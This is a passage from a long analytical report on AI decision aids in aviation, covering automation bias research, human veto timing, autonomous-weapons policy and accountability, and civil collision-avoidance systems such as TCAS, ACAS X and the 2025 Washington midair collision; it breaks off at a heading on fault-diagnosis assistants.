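Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to act on a false alarm, or to miss a problem because no alarm sounded.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested 25 airline pilots in a flight simulator. The automation sometimes failed without warning, for example by not making an altitude change. Pilots missed about 55% of these failures, although their instruments showed them. In another event, a computer message reported an engine fire while the other engine readings were normal. Every pilot who received the message eventually shut the engine down, though pilots had said beforehand that such a message would not be enough on its own. About two-thirds later remembered supporting signs of fire that had never appeared, much as the crew of the Vincennes believed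 they had seen a descent that never happened.

The researchers told a randomly chosen group of pilots that they would have to justify their performance, which made no clear difference. They had no group flying without automation, so the 55% doesn't show how many failures pilots would have missed anyway. A later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had such a group, but used 80 students on a simplified flying task. When the computer failed to point out an event, students who had its help responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had only the gauges. Trained pilots might well show a smaller difference.

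The opposite error, often called disuse, is ignoring a system when it is right. False alarms are one cause. In the earlier example, only 28% of the flags were right, so a pilot might reasonably stop reacting to them. But the flags covered 19 of the 20 hostile contacts, and a pilot who ignored them all would lose those 19 warnings. Some F-35 pilots did something similar when they switched off sensors to remove duplicate symbols.

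Observers can find it hard to tell disuse of automation from good judgement. Airline crews who don't follow a collision warning may be ignoring sound advice, or they may have the other aircraft in sight. The only way to tell is to compare the advice with the actual traffic.

### Attempts to correct trust

One remedy is to show how confident the software is in each answer. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) describes a test of this with 30 flight instructors. Each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with software that detected ice on the aircraft and suggested a response. Half the instructors knew only the software's overall reliability, while the other half received a continually updated confidence level. The second group stalled significantly less often and was more likely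 to try a different response when the first did not work.

This is good evidence for displaying confidence, because it comes from trained pilots and measures how well they flew rather than how they felt. But displaying confidence helps only if the confidence shown is accurate, and it can be far too high when two classifiers share a faulty emitter file.

Explanations have a similar weakness. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2021) reports experiments in which people judged the tone of reviews or answered reasoning questions with an AI's help. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct. The participants were not pilots, and an explanation such as "no IFF reply" gives a pilot something specific to check. That explanation would have helped on the Gettysburg only if the display had also shown that the IFF was down.

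Trainers can also let people see the software fail. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people diagnosed faults in a simulated process plant with a computer's advice. Those who had been given some wrong advice in training later checked more of the information behind each recommendation. Checking takes time, though, and plant operators usually have more of it than aircrews in combat.

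Another idea is to give crews a written description of the software. Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Model Cards for AI Teammates* with 60 university students and staff who had all played video games, divided into three groups of 20. In a computer game, each person controlled one aircraft and gave orders to another flown by software, working with it to search for targets and identify the enemy's weapons. One group first read a six-page "model card" describing how the software made decisions and what it was good and bad at. Another group practised with the software for a round, and the third received only basic instructions.

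The software's aircraft could survive more damage, so it made sense to send it on the dangerous work. The readers and those who had practised adopted this tactic sooner than the unprepared group. But the average scores were almost identical, at 1,287 for the readers, 1,295 for those who had practised and 1,275 for the unprepared group. The largest gap, 20 points, was less than a tenth of the usual spread between players. The readers' scores varied less, partly because many of them settled on a cautious plan that also ruled out very high scores.

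Some participants in the experiment also underused the automation. Six people who had not practised with the software avoided its automatic mode because they did not understand it, and seven players gave it so many orders that they neglected their own aircraft. In the two prepared groups, people with prior experience of AI scored lower on a three-question quiz about the software's behaviour, possibly because they assumed it worked like systems they already knew.

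Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a model card with practice. This seems sensible, but their results don't show that it corrects misplaced trust. They surveyed trust but didn't report the result. The software also followed fixed rules, and no enemy deceived it. Eight of those who read the card needed one or two four-minute rounds before they could use what they had read, which suggests that a document handed out just before a mission would be of limited use.

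### Does experience solve the problem?

Much of the discussion within the US Air Force treats too little trust as the main obstacle. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, expects that leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions before they are comfortable with AI agents. At a September 2026 conference, Michael Hiatt of the weapons company Epirus argued that trust is crucial when a threat leaves only seconds to respond (Barrett, 2026, *‘It’s not science fiction’*). He expects people to start in the loop and eventually move outside it. Hiatt was discussing ground defences against drones, and his company has an interest in customers trusting them, but the hope for aircraft is the same, that crews will use the software, see it work and come to rely on it.

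Experience can cure unjustified suspicion, but whether it produces the right amount of trust depends on what crews learn from it. If an adviser is wrong once in 100 uses, a pilot who uses it 50 times has about a 61% chance of never seeing an error. If it is wrong once in 1,000 uses, the chance is 95%. Most pilots would therefore see no errors from either adviser, though one makes ten times as many mistakes as the other. In combat, pilots may notice even fewer errors, because they may never find out that a contact was mislabelled.

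An adviser's accuracy also varies with the situation. Suppose a pilot alone identifies 80% of contacts correctly, while an adviser correctly identifies 90% of contacts with familiar signals but only 60% of those with new ones. The table gives the share of correct identifications for three ways of using the adviser.

| Contacts with new signals | Ignores the adviser | Always follows it | Follows it only on familiar signals |
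|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 80% | 84% | 88% |
| 50% | 80% | 75% | 85% |

In peacetime training, with few new signals, a pilot who learned to always follow the adviser would improve from 80% to 84% accuracy. In a war where half the signals were new, the same habit would reduce the pilot's accuracy to 75%, which is worse than having no adviser. More trust helped only where the adviser was more accurate than the pilot. The best results came from knowing when the adviser was less accurate, which requires the software to detect unfamiliar signals and flag them to the pilot.

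A pilot's good experience with one version of the software is only partial evidence about the next, because updates can change how the system performs. Engineers retrained Project Overwatch's model within minutes, and some F-35 software releases broke functions that had worked before. Exercises could provide better evidence, because the organisers know the true identity of every aircraft. After each exercise, a squadron could show its crews how often the system had been right, separately for familiar and unfamiliar contacts, and restart the count whenever the software changed.

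## Who should decide when the machine is faster than the crew?

How much authority a machine should have depends on what it is doing, how quickly it must act, and how much harm a mistake would cause. Pilots don't want to approve every movement of the F-35's radar, but many people would object if the same software launched a missile without the pilot's approval.

### Authority by function

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: collecting information, analysing it, choosing a response and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree.

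A ten-level scale describes the degree of automation. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to object before the computer acts. At level 7 it acts first and then informs the person, and at level 10 it ignores the person altogether. A human in the loop corresponds to level 5, and a human on the loop is closest to level 6.

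| Stage | Function in the cockpit | A plausible limit on the software |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Pointing the radar | Acts without asking |
| Analysing | Labelling a contact hostile | Acts, but shows its evidence |
| Choosing | Putting one threat first | Recommends |
| Carrying out | Pulling up before hitting the ground | Acts, but the pilot can interrupt |
| Carrying out | Releasing a weapon | Acts only after the pilot approves |

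The last two rows are at the same stage but have very different limits. Automatic ground collision avoidance returns control within seconds, and a needless pull-up usually does little damage, whereas a missile fired at the wrong aircraft can kill its crew.

Parasuraman and his colleagues accepted a high level of automation for collecting and analysing information if the automation was reliable. For risky decisions in air traffic control, they advised that the computer should suggest an option and leave the person to carry it out. The advice is sensible, but a pilot who must approve every shot still relies on the software that labelled the contacts.

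Some cases don't fit the table. The former EF-18 pilot writing for the Joint Air Power Competence Centre points out that an AI might be able to win a fight only by turning so hard that the pilot blacks out. Should the AI then fire by itself? Collision avoidance is a precedent for letting software fly the aircraft while the pilot is unconscious, but not for letting it choose targets.

### When a veto comes too late

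Suppose software may fire at an approaching contact unless the pilot objects, and it fires two seconds after sounding an alert. The pilot needs three seconds to understand what the software is about to shoot at, and one more to decide and press "cancel". By then, the missile has been gone for two seconds. The pilot is on the loop but has too little time to stop the launch.

The pilot could meet the deadline by cancelling every shot without looking. If 95 of every 100 planned shots were correct, this would prevent the five bad ones but also the 95 good ones. Never cancelling would allow all 100. In both cases, the pilot would not be judging the particular target.

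A veto gives real control only if:

warning time ≥ time to understand + time to decide + time to act

Here the right-hand side is four seconds, so the two-second warning is half of what the pilot needs. A four-second warning would still be too short whenever the pilot was slower than usual, so designers have to plan for slow responses as well as typical ones. Four seconds may also be optimistic, since the US standard for airliners gives crews five seconds just to start following a collision warning, without having to judge whether it is right.

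### Buying time for a decision

One remedy is to sound the alert earlier. If it came six seconds before the shot, the pilot would have two seconds to spare. But the software would be predicting further ahead, so it would raise more needless alerts. Suppose 100 contacts look dangerous six seconds before a predicted shot, and 60 of them have turned away by two seconds before it. The earlier alert interrupts the pilot 100 times instead of 40, and a pilot who is interrupted too often may stop paying attention.

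A pilot or commander could also decide before the fight, by allowing the software to fire only at incoming missiles, only inside a marked area, and only for the next ten minutes. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, proposes judging human control partly by such limits, using a test of time, geography and discernment. He calls the popular standard of "meaningful human control" useless until someone defines it.

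Approval in advance works best when the situation is predictable. Just Security gives the example of a commander who sends drones against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the approval covers each tank the drones find. Aircraft scatter much faster than tanks. If a pilot approves an attack on four escort fighters and they split up near an airliner, whether the attack stays within that approval depends on how well the software keeps the five tracks apart.

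The software could also begin with an action the pilot can undo. In the earlier missile example, a fighter 60 km from the enemy was in danger but could still escape by turning away. If the software made this turn immediately, the pilot would have time to decide whether to shoot. But the turn may leave the bombers a clear run to their target. Other actions can't be undone at all, such as a radar transmission that has revealed the aircraft's position. An action is reversible here if the pilot can undo it with little harm, and how much harm it does depends on the mission.

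### What the US directive requires

The main US policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It neither requires a person to approve every shot nor bans any particular weapon, according to a statement Breaking Defense quoted when the 2023 version came out. Just Security reports that the United States told the UN in 2016 that it had left the phrase vague on purpose, because the right level of judgment changes with the circumstances.

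The directive covers armed aircraft with crews on board. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service, although the deputy secretary can waive this in an urgent case. Under one of the exemptions, a supervised weapon needs no senior review if it defends a crewed aircraft against a sudden or overwhelming attack and selects only equipment ("materiel") as targets. Software that automatically shot down an incoming missile could qualify. It would be much harder to argue that the exemption covered a crewed enemy fighter that had not yet attacked.

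Under the directive, a weapon counts as supervised only if the operator can intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The system with the two-second alert would probably fail this test if its target were an airliner, whatever its manufacturer called it. The directive also requires displays to give clear feedback on a system's status. The Gettysburg's crew lacked that feedback when their identification equipment stopped working.

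These details may have changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon until early September to update the directive and ordered annual reviews. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for AI that is reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", which again depends on having enough time.

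A week later, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to warn against a rushed revision that shortened testing or limited operators' judgment. According to his office, one of his six questions was how the new version would prevent friendly fire by autonomous or AI-enabled systems. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, support removing bureaucratic barriers but note that the memorandum names no office to check that AI is safe and provides no money for the work.

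Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the department's own written guidelines, according to an October report by Congress's audit office described in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026). The projects the office surveyed included target-recognition software.

### Britain and the UN talks

In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), Britain's Ministry of Defence says it is unacceptable for weapons to identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement can mean supervising the system in real time or setting its limits beforehand. A British pilot might therefore satisfy the policy by approving an area and a type of target before take-off. Like the American wording, the British phrase doesn't specify how much involvement is enough, so that has to be settled case by case.

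No treaty specifically governs autonomous weapons. Countries have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus, so one government can block an agreement. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a non-binding resolution on the subject. The UN had hoped for a treaty by 2026 that would ban fully autonomous weapons. Just Security reported in July that governments had not met this goal, partly because they still disagreed about what such a weapon is.

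### Why ranking escapes most of the rules

All these rules focus on the moment when a system selects and attacks a target, and software that only ranks targets acts before that. The US directive covers only weapon systems, so it probably excludes a planning tool on a headquarters computer. It does cover ranking software inside an armed fighter, but it classes cueing potential targets to an operator, prioritising selected targets and timing when to fire as semi-autonomous functions. None of these requires senior review as long as the operator selects the targets.

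Yet the ranking can determine which target the pilot chooses. Suppose ten contacts appear and the pilot has time to examine only the two that the software ranks highest. The pilot will probably never look at the contact in sixth place, even if it is the real danger. The pilot still approves the shot, but only after choosing between two of the ten contacts.

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that people should discuss decision support and autonomous weapons separately, because an objection to one may not apply to the other. Decision support leaves the attack to a person, but the way it frames the options can discourage careful thought. In Task & Purpose, retired Lieutenant General David Deptula similarly distinguishes AI that supports the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, from AI that controls it. The example of the ten contacts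 is hard to classify this way, because the software formally supports the pilot but controls most of the outcome.

Regulators could close the gap by considering how much the software influences pilots' choices as well as what it has the authority to do. Testers could show pilots the same contacts in two different orders and count how often the chosen target changed. The software would deserve far closer scrutiny if the target changed in 40 cases out of 100 than if it changed in two.

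### Kendall's case for letting the machine decide

Frank Kendall, US Air Force secretary from 2021 to 2025, thinks AI should decide whom to kill once it does so better than a person. "Let the AI do it," he told an event held by the Mitchell Institute, an air power think tank, in July 2026. Military Times' *Let the AI do it* (2026) also reports his conditions. The Air Force would have to be confident of the result, test the software against specific rules, and train operators with it intensively. The machine should beat people even at their best, and it would also never be tired or afraid.

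The strength of this argument is that it compares the machine with real people. Human crews shot down the Black Hawks over Iraq and the airliner over the Gulf. If software would have made fewer such mistakes, requiring a human to decide would have caused more deaths. Schieman describes a similar argument from the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who suggested in 2009 that autonomous weapons might obey the laws of war more consistently than soldiers do.

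Kendall's principle is more convincing than his examples. One is a rifle range with pop-up targets, where the organisers know which targets are the right ones to shoot. Another is his own flight in an F-16 controlled by AI, which he judged to be as good as the experienced pilot in the other aircraft. His F-16 repeatedly reached the 10,000-foot minimum altitude, climbed back up and returned to the manoeuvre. The flight is evidence of how well the software flies, but provides very little evidence of whether it could distinguish an enemy from an airliner.

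Kendall (2026), in *Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons*, also doubts that a ban could work. He argues that there is no natural place to draw the line, because finding targets, inferring intent and planning an attack can all be automated by degrees. There is a sharp boundary at the trigger, but in modern electronics the trigger is a switch, and a government could secretly let software close it. To check for this, inspectors would need detailed designs that no country would hand over.

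This is a strong objection to a treaty that relies on inspection, but a weaker one to an air force's rules for its own pilots, because an air force can examine its own software.

### The case for requiring human judgment

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, called for treaties to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users can't adequately predict, and those designed or used to attack people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on targets and on the area, duration and scale of use, along with human supervision and the ability to switch the weapon off in time. It would also keep these weapons away from places where civilians are present.

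The practical concern is that someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. The ethical concern is that a person should not die because a sensor reading matched a stored profile. Software that intercepts missiles over open sea might well satisfy the proposed limits, but software that chose among aircraft near an airline route would be much less likely to.

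According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a growing number of governments and other organisations want regulation or a ban on ethical grounds. Some defenders of human judgment would let machines gather and merge information but want people to make decisions in which military advantage conflicts with humanitarian concerns, such as whether to destroy an enemy aircraft that might crash on a town.

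Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, challenges the assumption behind much of this debate, that a decision to kill is acceptable only if a human makes it. Some critics hold that whoever kills should be capable of suffering for it, and others that a machine can't follow the law because it lacks understanding and compassion. The second claim is partly a prediction about performance, so evidence could count against it. But someone who believes that killing requires a human conscience would not change their mind even if the software made no mistakes, so more accurate software won't end the dispute.

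### The person as a bottleneck

Other critics worry less about today's rules than about how speed will change them. Oliverio (2026) reports this concern from a September hearing in Washington in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The earlier time budget shows how that change could happen. With fast software, the pilot's checking and choosing took up most of the response time, so anyone trying to shorten it further would look first at those steps.

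The clearest evidence comes from headquarters, where staff usually have more time than a pilot does. Kane and Chaudhry write that in the Iran campaign US commanders used AI to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* describes a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. If checking each decision took one minute (an invented figure), about 17 people would have to work without a break to keep up. Five people could check only 300 decisions an hour, unless they cut each check to 18 seconds.

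Quick approval can let an old error through. Small Wars Journal relays the writer Baker's argument that the targeting system behind a strike on an Iranian school used outdated information, because the building had stopped being part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016 at the latest. Going from identifying a target to destroying it reportedly took four clicks. If Baker is right, a person could have prevented the strike only by asking how old the record was, and people have little reason to stop and ask when the process is fast.

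Kendall and these critics both expect competition to drive the technology forward. Kendall recalls representatives of several democracies saying they would pursue it because less principled countries would, and he concludes that governments should prepare for it. The critics conclude that governments should protect the time for human judgment now, before removing it becomes the easiest way to gain another few seconds. Kendall has the stronger argument for missile defence, where seconds matter and the target is a machine, but the critics have the stronger argument for a planned strike on a building, where a minute's delay seldom matters.

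### Can anyone measure "better"?

Applying Kendall's principle requires a way to tell when the machine is better. That is possible when the question has a factual answer, such as which aircraft in an exercise were playing the enemy.

Deciding whether to shoot is harder, because experts may disagree even when they know all the facts. Suppose a panel of experienced pilots reviews 100 simulated encounters and agrees on the right decision in 80. In the other 20, the pilots split evenly on whether to fire because an enemy is close to an airliner.

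The software makes the right decision in 78 of the 80 agreed cases, and the pilot in 74. In the 20 disputed cases, the software fires 16 times and the pilot six.

| Who writes the answer key | Software's score | Pilot's score |
|---|---:|---:|
| The half who would fire | 94 | 80 |
| The half who would hold fire | 82 | 88 |

The same decisions put the software 14 points ahead under one answer key and six points behind under the other. More test cases would make the scores more precise but would not show which key is right.

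The results still support relying on the software in the agreed cases, where it did better whichever answer key the testers used. In the disputed cases, the score mostly measures how closely the software matches the view of acceptable risk behind the key. Commanders could set that view openly, as they do with the table of losses that turns a probability into a label. They would then make the moral choice themselves, in advance, and the software would apply it. The software would have to recognise disputed cases, and no published test of a cockpit adviser has measured that.

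### Who answers for a wrong ranking?

Suppose an AI adviser marks a friendly aircraft as hostile and ranks it as the top threat. The pilot has four seconds to decide, sees nothing to contradict the adviser, and fires. An inquiry later finds that the emitter file was out of date.

How much the pilot should answer for depends on what was on the display and whether there was time to use it. The pilot made the final decision and is the easiest person to blame, but could not have discovered the old file in four seconds, and punishing one pilot would not stop the next from making the same mistake. The pilot would deserve more blame for ignoring a friendly transponder reply on the screen.

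According to the article for the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, if an AI-controlled aircraft killed people by mistake, the person responsible would most probably be the commander who ordered the mission, rather than the pilot or the programmer. A commander can at least refuse to use an adviser that has not passed its tests, or forbid shots based only on its label. In past inquiries, the Navy mainly blamed the Gettysburg's commanding officer, while the British inquiry into the Tornado spread the blame much more widely.

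Kendall would go further and hold designers, testers, buyers, operators and politicians to a legal duty to ensure that an autonomous weapon complies with the law of war. In some cases they might be liable even without proof of negligence. But each group could blame another. As a partial answer, he suggests making one named official responsible for certifying the system, much as officials certify that an aircraft is fit to fly.

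Certification would have to keep up with changes to the software. Under Directive 3000.09, a substantial change to an approved autonomous weapon's algorithms can require a new senior review. Ranking software that leaves the selection to the pilot does not need that review, so engineers could retrain it overnight without one.

The June memorandum doesn't settle this question. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's national security AI memo gets right and leaves unresolved* says the memorandum places accountability for AI in the military chain of command instead of with outside regulators. But the memorandum's sentence on commanders' accountability follows a list of duties about free speech, surveillance and privacy, and does not mention a pilot who shoots the wrong aircraft on a computer's advice.

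Any inquiry would need a record of what the pilot saw: the order of the list, the confidence shown, the software version, the emitter file, the table of losses and the seconds between the alert and the shot. The F-35's maintenance system cannot yet log every software reset automatically, so air forces should not assume such a record will exist unless they require one.

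## Could these systems carry over to civil flight?

The hardest dispute about AI copilots is over decisions about whom to shoot, which airline crews never have to make. But airline pilots still have to work out which nearby aircraft are dangerous and how to respond. Civil and military flight differ in the data the software receives, the number of people a mistake could kill, and the proof that regulators demand.

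### What changes outside combat

Most civil aircraft identify themselves by radio. Their transponders answer radio queries with altitude, and a newer system, ADS-B Out, broadcasts GPS position and velocity about once a second. The United States has required ADS-B Out in most controlled airspace since January 2020, according to *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigator. Civil software can therefore skip most of combat identification, including estimating how many contacts are hostile.

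Aircraft do not always broadcast their position, though. The NTSB found that eight of the 25 helicopters in one Army battalion near Washington had no recent record of broadcasting ADS-B Out, and all eight had a wrongly programmed time setting. Since 2023, airliners near war zones have also picked up false GPS signals, which can shift their calculated position and set off false terrain warnings.

A fighter carries one or two people and an airliner may carry 200. Airlines also make roughly 40 million flights a year, so a fault that appears once in 10,000 flights would appear about 4,000 times a year across the world's fleet.

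| Military function | Civil use | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking threats | Warnings of traffic and terrain | Urgency depends on time, not on intent |
| Merging sensor reports | A single traffic display | Other aircraft supply much of the data |
| Diagnosing faults | The same | Stricter proof |
| Recovering from a dive | Emergency descent and landing | Gentler manoeuvres |
| Identifying enemies, evading missiles, choosing weapons | Almost none | Nobody is normally attacking |

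### Threat ranking by time

Airliners already carry a threat-ranking system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). The FAA ordered large airliners to carry it in 1989, three years after an airliner and a light aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, killing 82 people. TCAS II, the version that gives instructions, has been required on certain commercial aircraft since 1993, according to *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026).

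TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates how long each will take to arrive:

time to conflict ≈ range ÷ closing speed

An aircraft 6 km away and closing at 240 m a second is 25 seconds away. One 4 km away but closing at 80 m a second is 50 seconds away, so the more distant aircraft is more urgent. Between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, TCAS II typically gives a "traffic advisory" at 40 seconds, which prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft. At 25 seconds it gives a "resolution advisory", an instruction to climb, descend or change vertical speed. It gives neither if the two aircraft will pass at safely different altitudes.

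The formula fails when two aircraft are close together and closing slowly. If they are 600 m apart and closing at 10 m a second, the calculated time is 60 seconds, which seems safe, but a slight turn by either pilot could bring them together much sooner. TCAS therefore also reacts when an aircraft comes within a set distance, whatever the calculated time.

Like a fighter's radar, TCAS measures range well and direction poorly. At 5 km, a bearing error of 5 degrees shifts the other aircraft's apparent position about 440 m sideways, a distance that a helicopter flying at 50 m a second would take nearly 9 seconds to cover. The system can't reliably work out the helicopter's heading from such measurements, so most TCAS displays show a symbol with no direction. An aircraft with ADS-B In, which receives other aircraft's ADS-B broadcasts, gets the velocity directly and can draw an arrowhead. Combining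 the two sources is a simple form of sensor fusion, and probably the part of the F-35's approach that transfers most easily.

### Überlingen: two conflicting instructions

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter were converging at 36,000 feet over Überlingen in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was working two screens, and maintenance had disabled part of his conflict warning system. He noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

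The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS and descended. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that TCAS was instructing them to climb, but the crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction to descend. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the first TCAS instructions, killing all 71 people on board the two planes, many of them schoolchildren.

The Tupolev could have passed below the Boeing, as the controller intended, if the Boeing had stayed level, and it would have passed above if it had climbed as TCAS instructed. TCAS units coordinate by radio so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends, but the controller had no part in that exchange and did not know that TCAS had issued any instructions.

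German investigators found that the rules on which instruction took priority were incomplete and partly contradictory. International rules now require pilots to follow a resolution advisory even when it conflicts with the controller's instruction. Engineers also improved the software that reverses an instruction when one crew does not comply. An AI assistant would add another source of guidance. If it advised a descent while TCAS called for a climb, the crew would need to know beforehand which to obey, because 36 seconds leaves little time to decide.

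### From fixed rules to a computed table

ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS II, has versions for airliners (Xa), helicopters (Xr) and uncrewed aircraft (Xu). TCAS applies rules and thresholds that engineers wrote. For ACAS X, engineers instead wrote a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and a list of penalties for unwanted outcomes. A computer then worked out the action with the lowest expected penalty for each possible situation and stored the results in a table that the aircraft carries.

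In a small example with invented numbers, a collision carries a penalty of 1,000 points and an instruction carries a penalty of 10, because a needless one disrupts the flight. The computer starts near the end of the encounter. With 15 seconds left and the aircraft still on course to meet, the chance of a collision is 10% without an instruction and 2% with one. The average penalty for doing nothing is therefore 100 points. The average penalty for giving an instruction is 30 points, 20 for the remaining collision risk and 10 for the instruction itself, so the table entry for this situation is to give one.

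The computer then steps back to 25 seconds. An instruction now would leave a 0.5% chance of collision, so its penalty is 5 + 10 = 15. If the system waits, there is a 30% chance that the aircraft will still be on course ten seconds later, when the best action has a penalty of 30. The penalty for waiting is therefore 0.3 × 30 = 9, and the table lists waiting as the better choice. If 60% of such aircraft stayed on course, the penalty for waiting would be 18, and the table would list an immediate instruction instead.

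The real table covers the two aircraft's difference in altitude, their vertical speeds, the time left and any instruction already in force. Because sensors are imprecise, the software looks up several possible situations and weights each by its probability. Someone still has to choose the penalties, much as commanders choose the ones that turn a probability into the label "hostile". The NTSB lists ACAS X's methods as probabilistic modelling and "machine learning-based algorithms", but engineers calculated the core table from a model they wrote, not from examples. The table stays fixed in flight, so engineers can inspect and test its entries beforehand.

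In simulated encounters, ACAS Xa improved safety by 20% and cut alerts by 65% compared with TCAS II, according to general FAA studies that the NTSB cites. Engineers completed the standard in 2018, and European regulators accepted it in March 2025. But when the NTSB finished its report in January 2026, no airline was using ACAS Xa and no rule required airlines to switch.

### Would Starsage have prevented the Washington collision?

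On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. Shubhi Mishra, whose company makes the voice assistant Starsage, said that with this technology at the FAA "that never would have happened", according to Defence Industry Europe. The accident investigation offers a way to test her claim.

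*On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) sets out the NTSB's analysis for Congress. The controller had asked the airliner to circle to a different runway. About two minutes before the collision, he told the helicopter crew about the airliner, but they did not hear the word "circling" because of poor reception. The helicopter's instructor pilot replied that they had the traffic in sight and would keep clear of it. Homendy thinks the instructor had probably fallen into a habit of answering before he had found the aircraft, as another Army instructor admitted doing with distant traffic.

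About 20 seconds before the collision, a conflict alert sounded in the tower. The controller asked the helicopter crew again whether they could see the airliner and told them to pass behind it. Someone in the helicopter pressed a transmit button for 0.8 seconds, which blocked the words "pass behind that". At almost the same moment, the airliner's TCAS announced "Traffic, traffic". It gave no instruction to climb, because TCAS II blocks such instructions below 900 feet during a descent. The airline crew saw the helicopter about one second before impact.

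Part of Mishra's claim is plausible. The controller had up to 12 aircraft on his frequencies, and he and the pilots made 29 transmissions in the last two minutes. An assistant dedicated to one crew would not have had to serve other aircraft. An earlier warning was also technically possible. In the NTSB's simulation, equipment using ADS-B In would have warned the airline crew 59 seconds before the collision and again at 35 seconds, giving the helicopter's direction and distance each time.

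The helicopter crew's tablets already had software that could have shown an alert 48 seconds before the collision. But the tablets were probably strapped to the pilots' thighs, and pilots flying low at night with night vision goggles rarely looked at them. The tablets' audio did not reach their helmets. A voice warning over the radio might have reached the crew, but another transmission could have blocked it, as happened to the controller's message.

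Starsage would also have had to warn the crew without being asked, because a crew that believes it has the traffic in sight has no reason to ask. Its warnings would have had to be selective. Homendy reports that aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically about 390 times a month. Warning of every such case would have meant about 13 alerts a day, nearly all for aircraft that went on to pass safely.

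Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory reran the encounter for the NTSB with different collision avoidance equipment and small variations in the sensor data. They counted a near miss whenever the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

| Change to the equipment | Estimated cut in near-miss risk |
|---|---:|
| TCAS II on the airliner, with instructions allowed down to 300 feet | More than 65% |
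| ACAS Xa on the airliner, with instructions allowed down to 300 feet | More than 90% |
| Draft version of ACAS Xr on the helicopter | More than 50% |

With its present limits, ACAS Xa would have given its first traffic warning 8 seconds earlier than TCAS II but would not have issued an instruction. The reductions in simulated risk are probably optimistic, because the simulated pilots obeyed every instruction after five seconds, while real airline crews in Europe often respond late or too weakly. Even with that assumption, systems built for this task did not eliminate the simulated risk. Nobody has published a similar test of Starsage, so the claim of "never" goes well beyond the evidence.

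Engineers set the low-altitude limit partly because aircraft waiting on the ground were triggering instructions in aircraft about to land. Modern transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, but the NTSB found that nobody had adjusted the limit to reflect this. Lowering it could still disrupt safe landings, because pilots could be instructed to climb just before touchdown. *Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop* describes an exercise in which NASA has begun asking pilots about the change.

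Responding to alerts also takes effort. NTSB investigators had two airline crews fly the approach in a simulator and search for traffic for five seconds after a TCAS warning. One crew ended up too high and abandoned the landing, and both of its pilots rated the workload 7 out of 10, a level they could not tolerate. A warning that includes the other aircraft's direction should shorten the search, but a busy crew still has to listen to it.

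No assistant in either cockpit would have corrected the underlying hazard, a helicopter route placed very close to a runway's approach path. A helicopter at the permitted 200 feet over the eastern riverbank would pass only about 75 feet below an airliner on that approach. Flying's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision* quotes the probable cause, which begins with the FAA's decision to put the route there. The FAA removed that part of the route in March 2025.

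In December 2026, congressional negotiators agreed on a bill that would require ADS-B In by 2031 (Walsh, 2026, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*). Both chambers still have to pass it. Routine military flights would also lose their exemption from broadcasting ADS-B Out (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026, *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT*). The main US pilots' union wants the receivers built into the flight deck instead of on portable devices, with alerts that crews can see and hear (Walsh, 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*). The silent tablets in the Black Hawk strongly support the union's position.

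### An assistant for faults

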